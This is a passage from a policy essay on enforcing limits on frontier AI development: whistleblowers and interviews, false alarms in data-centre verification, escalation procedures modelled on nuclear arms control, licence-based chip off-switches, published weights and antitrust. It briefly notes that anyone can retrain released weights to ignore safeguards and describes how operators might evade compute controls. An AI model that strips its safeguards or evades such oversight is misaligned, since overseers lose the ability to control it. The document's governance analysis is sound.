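Staff are the cheapest detectors available, and Baker and colleagues' six layers of evidence include both whistleblower programmes and interviews. How well they work depends largely on how many people know about a breach. The formula given earlier for sampling data-centre records also works here, with the people who know in place of the illicit records and each person's chance of reporting in place of the share checked. It gives these chances that at least one person reports the breach:

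| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | Each has a 1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 150 | 14% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row is a realistic size for a secret project. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of compute, as quoted in *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It. The formula assumes that people decide separately, but colleagues who share a culture and a stake in the company often don't. At Volkswagen, no insider is known to have told regulators about the cheating until August 2015, when an employee did so against instructions. By then the road tests had been public for 15 months.

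Whistleblower laws can make each person more likely to report. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and brief directors every quarter. Lawyers disagree about whether New York's law protects whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the duties the states share, but Davis Wright Tremaine found none for New York in its more detailed comparison.

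Whistleblowers need protection because AI companies have had strong ways to keep people quiet. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking equity they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice.

For well-paid engineers, rewards may work better than whistleblower protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion. The same share of the maximum fine for a first violation of an AI law would be at most $300,000, which might not tempt someone with several million dollars in company shares. A reward scheme for AI would need much larger fines or its own fund.

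Interviews reach people who would never come forward. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 employees know about a forbidden training run. If inspectors interview 50 staff at random, they have about a 40% chance of reaching at least one of the 20, and they would need about 280 for a 95% chance. They would find someone who knows much faster by interviewing the people who schedule jobs on the largest clusters. Even then, the interview exposes the run only if that person tells the truth or contradicts a colleague.

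Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public channels for whistleblowers, so that people can report violations without revealing company or state secrets. They note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Proving such a breach would require no measurement. Lie detectors might eventually help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

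### Where licensing needs measurement

Each of these tools can do some of its work with ordinary evidence, such as documents and testimony. The need for technical measurement varies with the question the regulator is asking:

| Tool | Ordinary evidence is enough to | Measurement is needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Ban without permission | Refuse a public release because the company hasn't shown it is safe | Decide when a model is safe enough, or find training nobody declared |
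| Named officers | Prove that someone hid a cluster or a test result | Prove that a claimed capability or safety level was false |
| Liability | Compensate victims of a visible accident | Show which system caused a disputed harm |
| Inspectors on site | Check that staff follow procedures | Establish what a large cluster is running |
| Audits | Check that promised tests took place | Judge whether the tests were good enough, or how the company divided its compute |
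| Incident reports | Learn about failures that staff noticed | Find failures that staff didn't notice |
| Insiders | Expose a breach that many people know about | Find one that few people know about or AI agents carried out |

Most of the difficulty comes in granting a licence. Older licensing systems rely on measurements that engineers, doctors and accountants developed over decades, such as clinical trials, flight tests and the capital a bank holds against its loans. An AI regulator would start with the noisy capability tests described earlier. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* relies mainly on examiners and penalties, but it puts a common scale of hazards first and warns, "Without these standards, nothing else works." It would give government agencies six months to publish one.

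A regulator without such a scale can set conditions on conduct, such as keeping records, naming a responsible officer and observing a waiting period before using a new model. These conditions can start now and are worth having because they reduce carelessness, but a company could meet all of them with a model that was too dangerous to release. The alternative is to let officials use their judgement, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the risk cap they favour more exposed to government malice and incompetence.

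Unlicensed developers are fairly easy to find while only a handful of American companies can afford frontier training. A regulator knows who those companies are and can question their staff, landlords and chip suppliers. This will get harder as training gets cheaper. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain used earlier, matching a model that now takes $140 million to train would cost about $23 million after one year and $4 million after two. Thousands of firms could afford $4 million, so a regulator would need records of who has the chips to know where to send its inspectors. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers rules on domestic uses of AI broadly feasible, but argues that controlling AI development worldwide is fundamentally different from controlling earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, because verification is difficult.

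## What follows when a breach is found

When a verifier challenges a record from a monitored data centre, the sealed environment may re-run the request and get a different answer. The company may have used a model it didn't declare, but it's also possible that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a memory chip or that the checking software mishandled an unusual request. The mismatch alone doesn't show which of these happened, a difficulty Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but accepting every excuse would make cheating easy.

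### Ten false alarms a day

Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose inspectors make a million checks a day and one check in 100,000 fails because of a fault or a software error:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false alarms a day

That is 3,650 a year with nobody cheating. The error rate is only an illustration, since nobody has yet run a complete system.

Suppose a company breaks the rules and causes one genuine alarm a day. Inspectors will see an average of 11 alarms a day instead of 10, but the number of false alarms varies by about three from day to day, so the extra one won't stand out. Over 100 days they would expect 1,000 false alarms, give or take about 32, and the violations would raise the total to about 1,100. That excess is clear only if the inspectors know the normal rate of false alarms to within a few per cent. Cankaya therefore wants both sides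 to test the system beforehand and record what usually causes false alarms.

Making fewer checks also reduces false alarms. At the same error rate, the 3,000 random checks a day used earlier would give one false alarm about every 33 days, so people could examine each one.

Repeating a check will clear up some cases. If the checking computer made the mistake, a second re-run will probably match the record. If the fault occurred when the model first answered, the record is wrong and no re-run will reproduce it. Cheating with an undeclared model looks the same, so the inspectors have to ask the company for more information.

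### A ladder of disclosure

Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last. The series must end by attributing the mismatch to technical error or to malice. He doesn't design the steps, but Baker and colleagues list options that could serve.

The verifier would first ask for clarification. Arms control scholars have recommended a standing commission of experts for this, so that misunderstandings don't turn into accusations. The verifier could then investigate the suspect cluster more closely. If the cluster held 50 illicit records, checking one record in 1,000 would find at least one about 5% of the time, while checking one in ten would find at least one more than 99% of the time. Investigations take up the company's time and money, which gives an honest company a reason to keep its equipment in order.

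If the cause is still unclear, the tests could report more than a yes or no, though even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm. People could then read the records directly, beginning with the company's own staff, who may already have access. As a last resort, the verifier's inspectors would read the company's code, which would sacrifice the confidentiality the system was built to protect.

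In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the company switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Based on the spending figure used earlier, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $110 million a day, so a week's pause over a software bug would waste more than $700 million. A pause would also do nothing about undeclared clusters.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Without them, a company could commit many small violations, each with a plausible excuse, that together amount to a serious one.

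Somebody still has to decide which explanation is true and what to do about it. Cankaya considers this partly a political question and leaves it open.

### From inspectors to governments

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that makes the formal finding. The Board then calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are weak. It can suspend or end its assistance to the country, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, but sanctions and the use of force are up to governments. VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history.

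The most recent Iranian case shows that the response to a breach can be only loosely connected to the finding. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations but put off reporting it to the Security Council, according to a UK government statement (2025). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month. The Board voted to refer Iran only on 9 September 2026, the country's first referral in 20 years, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). The breach concerned uranium traces that inspectors had spent years investigating (Al-Monitor, 2026). By the time of the referral, Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, including its three enrichment plants, for more than a year, so the governments' response had left the agency less able to check the sites that mattered most.

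An inspectorate for AI could run into trouble sooner. The United States and China would be the most important countries to check, and both can veto any action by the Security Council.

### The Russian missile and the Iraqi tubes

The INF Treaty had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres since 1987. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a cruise missile later identified as the 9M729. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that the State Department repeated the charge every year until 2018. In March 2017 an American official confirmed that Russia had begun deploying the missile, but Russia denied any violation.

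The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained that Russia had disguised the programme by combining two kinds of test to develop a banned missile. It tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and then tested it at shorter range from a mobile launcher.

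The treaty also had a commission of the kind that arms control scholars recommend. It met in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle the dispute. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's launch container and gave its range as 480 kilometres, 20 kilometres below the banned range, but nobody could verify that by looking at the container. The treaty's procedure had no step that could produce a finding binding on both sides.

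The United States suspended its participation in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*, the Arms Control Association writes that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after President Trump announced in October 2018 that he planned to withdraw. Russia kept the missile. The violator was a government, unlike the suspects in the CFC-11 case.

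Cankaya cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. The American-led invasion began 13 days later, and investigators afterwards found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

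Iraq was hard to believe because it had obstructed earlier inspectors and destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. An AI company that lost its records would have a similar problem, because it would fail the verifier's challenges. An escalation ladder with fixed deadlines could protect an honest company or country from a hasty judgement if the accusers waited for the result, but it could not have made Russia give up its missile.

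### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers therefore want to build part of the response into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a signed digital licence permits a fixed amount of work, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

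Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a version for future AI chips that works as follows:

1. The chip starts with a work allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. Its owner sends the number to the licensing authority, which signs it with a private key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
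4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the chip generates a new number each time. The authority can stop the chip by refusing to renew its licence, so an owner gains nothing by disconnecting it to block an "off" signal. The chip also holds no secret that a thief could extract, whereas location checks were vulnerable because they relied on one. Petrie would put thousands of separate locks on each chip, each controlling a basic function such as adding numbers. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip.

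*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could also block particular kinds of work. A second processor, in the same tamper-proof case, would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. It could stop a training run that passed a limit on operations, or one whose model scored too high on a capability test. It couldn't detect what people did with the results, since a model looking for software flaws may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

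The length of a licence determines how much work a cheat can finish after the authority decides to act. The training run in the earlier example took 100 days on 26,000 H100s. If the authority refused to renew the chips' licences, the owner could complete at most another 1% of the run with one-day licences, but 90% with 90-day ones. Very short licences are risky for honest users, because a broken network connection could shut down a data centre. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup.

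Chips already in use are a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart think a software update might add licences to them, but they consider this very unlikely to be secure against a state. Security cameras might help if inspectors had access to the building.

A country that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by making new ones without locks. Petrie and colleagues think an agreement could survive this if detection were fast enough to keep a defector's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, and if each side saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination and valued victory at no more than about 1.5 times the deal. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If the deal is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, defecting at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, roughly the same as staying. A government that valued victory at twice the deal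 would get 1.35 from defecting and have a reason to leave.

### Who holds the keys

Petrie names domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible licensing authorities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing under a central authority as a "controllable pause button". If a single key signed every licence, a thief could use it to license every chip, and anyone who destroyed it and its backups would permanently disable them all. Petrie therefore recommends that several independent parties sign each licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar arrangement for starting frontier training runs.

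The number of signatures required determines who has power over the chips:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

A two-key licensing system, with one key each, would not suit the United States and China. If one signature were enough, each country could license its own chips. If both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by not signing. Adding more keyholders would prevent this, but the two rivals would then have to trust outsiders with a large part of their economies.

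Critics also object that built-in controls weaken security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that the Chip Security Act, an American bill to track exported AI chips, could create new vulnerabilities. After Chinese authorities raised questions about its processors, Nvidia said they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the text does not require a kill switch. In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

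Hardware enforcement also makes false alarms more damaging, since some designs respond to tampering by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts from tamper-proof cases could disrupt clusters of thousands of chips. If each chip in a cluster of 26,000 had one false alert every ten years, the cluster would have about seven a day.

A simple licence reveals little about what a chip is doing, but a processor that monitors all the chip's data could reveal a great deal. O'Gara and colleagues worry that a regulator with too much information and control could restrict legitimate business or personal freedoms. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have significant potential for abuse, and propose requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also describe chips that would only verify claims, giving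 governments no new power to coerce.

Petrie's design doesn't cover how the authority would decide whether to renew a licence. The keyholders would have to rely on the same ambiguous evidence as any other regulator, but a refusal would take effect automatically.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A government can switch chips back on after a false alarm, and a company can withdraw and restore a model that runs on its own servers. The Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026 restricted only foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored them later that month, after the department lifted the controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill it covers, introduced in July, would let the Department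 of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies and would fine companies that refused up to $20 million a day.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order or fine can bring them back. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and anyone can copy them, change them or train the model to ignore its safeguards. At the connection speed used earlier, even a trillion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes to copy. R1 fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Even if governments seized every large cluster, people could still run R1 on machines that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

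Petrie and colleagues propose keeping weights encrypted so that only approved chips can use them. The weights must be encrypted before they leave the developer, because one unencrypted copy would defeat the protection. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a limit on releasing weights also depends on the developer's security.

If a model runs on a company's servers, a regulator can suspend access while it works out whether a bad test result was a mistake. Once the model's weights are published, investigators can find out what went wrong but can't undo the release. A limit on dangerous weights therefore has to take effect before release, and an ambiguous test result is a stronger reason to delay publishing weights than to delay launching a hosted service.

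Supporters of open models value this permanence because no government can cut off the models' users, as the Commerce Department's order did in June. Requiring approval before publication gives up some of that protection. The case for requiring approval is strongest when testers have evidence of a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, and weaker when a model has only crossed a general threshold for compute or capability.

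## Is the choice between technical fixes and institutional change a real one?

Most limits on AI need both technical fixes and institutional change, so the choice between them is usually a false one. A law that requires approval before a company publishes a model's weights, for example, works only if the regulator has tests that detect dangerous abilities and the company has security good enough to stop thieves from copying the weights first. The tests, in turn, limit the company only if a law or contract obliges it to act on the results. The distinction still matters for some tools, though, and some limits need far less technology than others.

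### Tools that serve a rule

Researchers who build such tools call their field technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools "for supporting the effective governance of AI". The paper describes three ways the field can help. It can identify a problem that needs a response, for example when advances in video generation make convincing fakes more likely. It can inform a choice between policies, such as registration and disclosure, whose effects depend on technical details. It can also make a rule easier to enforce or comply with, as network taps and chip licences would.

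*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* sorts the field's unsolved problems into a grid of 16 combinations, with assessment, access, verification and security each applied to data, compute, models and deployment. Two further tasks, turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the whole industry, apply across the grid. The paper leaves out work that makes AI systems themselves safer, unless it supports governance. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would therefore be excluded, but proving to a regulator which model a company is running is included.

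In a talk with the same title as the paper, Bucknall (2024) said the field's work is "strictly in service of socio-technical, political and other solutions". The paper warns against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values. It concludes that even solving every problem on its list would not solve AI governance. Engineers can't decide, for instance, which countries should have a say in international rules.

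History firmly supports the claim that instruments do little without a rule in force. For example, New START's measuring equipment still worked when Russia suspended its part in the treaty. The claim that rules need instruments is weaker, since Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market without any test for harm to a foetus.

The phrase "in service of" also describes an intention. A company could build an excellent monitoring tool, present it as support for governance, and then cite it as proof that no law is needed.

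### Who controls the tool and who pays

The old worry about technological fixes therefore still applies, but more narrowly, and the same software can be either a technical fix or part of an institutional change. A company could build the compute database that Dean and Larsen describe and publish a figure from it only when the figure looked good. Under their proposal, the company would report on a fixed schedule, an auditor would check the numbers, and a false report would bring penalties. The two arrangements differ in who decides when to measure, who sees the result, and who faces the consequences of a bad one.

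Anthropic's voluntary disclosures fall somewhere between technical fixes and institutional change. The company gave outsiders information that no law required it to share, but it chose the week it reported on and could end METR's check of its compute before METR reached a conclusion. Disclosures like these replace a rule only if they persuade legislators that a rule is unnecessary.

Who controls a system also affects the engineering needed to check it. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes a developer's checks on a system it fully controls from an outsider's checks on a system someone else operates. The outsider faces all the developer's technical difficulties and must also consider whether the evidence can be trusted, so a regulator can't simply adopt a company's internal tools.

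Control can be shared. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept private from the others. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today for commercial models, though he would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

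Somebody still has to write the tests. Harack points out that the verifier may need to keep them secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may also contain dangerous information. Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, wants safety benchmarks to be public and easy to interpret (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Secret tests are harder to game, but citizens have to trust the tester because they cannot see what standard a model has met. A regulator could publish sample questions and hide the rest, but how much to hide is a choice about accountability.

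Defensive technology is a clearer case of a tool proposed instead of a limit. Supporters argue that society could fix its software and adapt to dangerous models, as it has adapted to most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, welcome such work but think it would fall short. They expect some AI-assisted attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, to be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Attackers may also have a head start, even where defenders eventually win.

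Adaptation also shifts the cost from the model's developer, which loses sales under a limit, to every hospital and town council that has to repair its computers. Yet a country doesn't need a rival's consent to strengthen its defences, as it does for a treaty. Governments should want better defences whether or not they limit AI, but those defences are a poor reason to give up on limits.

A tool that supports a rule can still be misused. Reuel and colleagues note that governments could also use hardware for monitoring the largest models to spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

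### Inspectors in place of instruments

How much a limit depends on new technology varies with what it allows to continue. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. They still thought that governments could probably verify many agreements even if the need came very soon, because inspectors with more access could often make up for missing technology. The same trade is possible for several kinds of check:

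| Missing technology | What could replace it | What the replacement costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that prove their own location | Inspectors who count chips, with cameras to watch them | Foreign officials inside data centres |
| Power readings that reliably identify training | Temporary access to a company's code, to learn what its normal work looks like | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Proof that a training run stays within a limit | A ban on all training, or closed data centres | Lost research, and perhaps lost service to customers |

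Closing data centres is the crudest option and needs the least new equipment. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks verification tools would let the data centres turn back on.

Inspecting data centres instead of closing them could save a lot of money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, so a year's closure would leave roughly that much capacity idle at one company. Cankaya's goal is for verification equipment to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. If that ratio held for the whole bill, Anthropic could keep its data centres open under inspection for less than $4 billion a year.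 Nobody has shown that a full system can meet the goal, but inspection could cost several times that much and still cost less than closure.

MIRI's draft treaty combines inspection with technical safeguards. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features on the chips would allow more uses with fewer intrusive visits. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their plan would be "technically sufficient if implemented today", but that the political will did not yet exist. They also warned that new ways of developing AI would weaken the plan. Kaplan disclosed a change of this kind, that frontier models need less training compute than outsiders had assumed.

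Crude limits might also give governments time to develop finer ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping the memory of AI servers every few minutes, which would erase newly trained weights before a company could finish copying them to the servers that answer customers. At 10 gigabits a second, the connection speed used earlier, a company could copy about 375 gigabytes in five minutes, a little over a third of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. The post estimates that measures like this might take a year to introduce, and that developers would need at least another year to find training methods that got around them. That would give governments two years to build better verification. The estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for a workaround, which is doubtful because METR thinks AI already accounts for most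 of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They think governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with serious effort, could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons, where neither side is likely to allow the access needed to check compliance.

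That exception shows where the substitution argument is weak. Access can replace technology only if the party being checked grants access or a court can compel it. Scher and Thiergart make the substitution conditional on "sufficient political will", by which they mean something like the American response to the September 11 attacks, but worldwide. A domestic regulator needs far less political will. Between rivals, the substitution often replaces an engineering problem with a diplomatic one, as American negotiators found when they realised they couldn't accept their own demand for inspections anywhere at any time.

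### What happens if inference checks come first

The order in which engineers develop these tools affects which agreements governments can choose. Cankaya expects that the rules the United States and China negotiate will depend largely on whether each side can verify compliance.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in checks that confirm a data centre is running only approved models. Plan A recommends starting with these inference-only checks and adding verified training later, and Amodo has been developing them. Lui supports this work but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it. Inference-only checks suit a worldwide pause on training. Checks on training itself are harder to build but would let some training continue within agreed limits.

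If only the inference checks are ready when talks begin, a government that would accept a cap on training but not a complete pause has no way to verify the cap. It may then reject limits altogether, even though a workable compromise existed in principle.

A complete pause also freezes the ranking of countries. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The AI Futures Project's Plan A offers a different inducement. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Companies can't catch up without training, so that offer needs the harder kind of verification. Inference checks alone would support a complete pause, the version of the deal that China has the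 most reason to refuse.

There is still a good case for starting with them. They are closer to working and share parts, such as network taps and the sealed environment, with checks on training. Lui's warning applies mainly to funders and governments that might stop there.

Who does the research also matters, because a state may distrust a tool that its rival designed alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to organise research that both countries could trust. Its abstract groups the options into checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that they vary in maturity.

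### Unready tools as a reason to wait

Opponents of a limit can accurately point out that the tools to enforce it are not ready. American officials used the uncertainty of seismic measurements in much the same way during the test-ban talks. Opponents could also cite the July statement by AI employees, although its signatories wanted governments to start building the missing tools.

The usual reply is that better tools make an agreement less burdensome and therefore more likely. David (in Somerville) holds this view, and Harack and colleagues argue that investment in verification now can shape what is politically possible later. Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could help bring about agreements. The nuclear record only partly supports this view. Spy satellites probably helped make SALT I possible, but a complete test ban came decades after seismologists could monitor one.

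Funding the research is therefore weak evidence that a government will accept a limit once the research succeeds. The United States paid for most of the advances in seismology and then kept asking for more certainty. It would be a better sign if a government publicly committed, before the results were in, to a level of accuracy it would accept. Its willingness to adopt a cruder limit in the meantime would also help distinguish sincere doubt about the instruments from plain refusal.

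Another reason the tools are not ready is that few people have worked on them. In *AI Verification is needed*, Amodo traces the field to a paper that researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published in 2020. Years later, in *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya called verification an "orphaned problem" because influential people had noticed it but had not met to agree on the next steps or who would take them. About 40 people attended the workshop he was reporting on, which the Future of Life Institute had initiated. *AViD Workshop 2026* records more than 100 at a meeting in May 2026.

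Governments could quickly increase funding for enforcement tools. Project Vela, a US program to detect nuclear tests, raised American funding for basic seismology roughly 25-fold. But Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. A government that waits for finished tools before preparing laws and inspectors will probably fall further behind.

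### Limits that the law may forbid

Better technical tools would not remove some legal obstacles. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

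American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may lawfully make the same decision independently, so the subscribers have to show an actual agreement, and public statements alone are weak evidence of one. A formal pact to slow down would be much easier to challenge, and good intentions might not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to low prices and unsafe buildings.

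Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and it settled the case that year. A court would need some way to distinguish an agreement like that from a sincere pause for safety.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Antitrust experts seem wary of a waiver. Most respondents in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

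Two other routes avoid much of the problem. Congress could impose the same limit on every company, and courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law. A company can also act alone, but its rivals may not follow, which is the reason for wanting an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that Amodei's latest essay combines a five-part plan for legislation with steps Anthropic has already taken on its own.

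Verification could ease antitrust concerns a little. Companies that check each other's compute may exchange commercially sensitive information, which can itself raise such concerns. A system that reports only whether each company has complied would reduce that exchange, but the promise to slow down would still be an agreement between competitors.

### Officials who explain the evidence away

Even with sound instruments and a valid law, someone has to interpret the results. Plan A aims to deter deliberate cheating through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapses. This gives both governments a strong reason not to cheat, but it gives an individual official much less reason to report an awkward finding, such as a gap in the compute records that may be a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project.

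Critics of the plan point out that people's decisions cause most of its own failure scenarios. In these scenarios, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve a system whose risks they have underestimated, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares the others to respond. Supervisors of the Davis-Besse reactor and Silicon Valley Bank made the same kind of mistake, even though they already had warnings on file.

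Plan A's openness is a partial answer, because outside scientists can challenge an official's reading of research that everyone can see. This happened with CFC-11, when independent teams analysed the air samples and China's denials did not settle the question. But verification between rivals depends on revealing as little as possible, and a sealed environment might release only a pass or a fail. If a minister dismissed a failed check as a software fault, outside scientists would have almost nothing to examine. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who must see the underlying records after a failed check, and by requiring any official who dismisses the result to give the other side written reasons.
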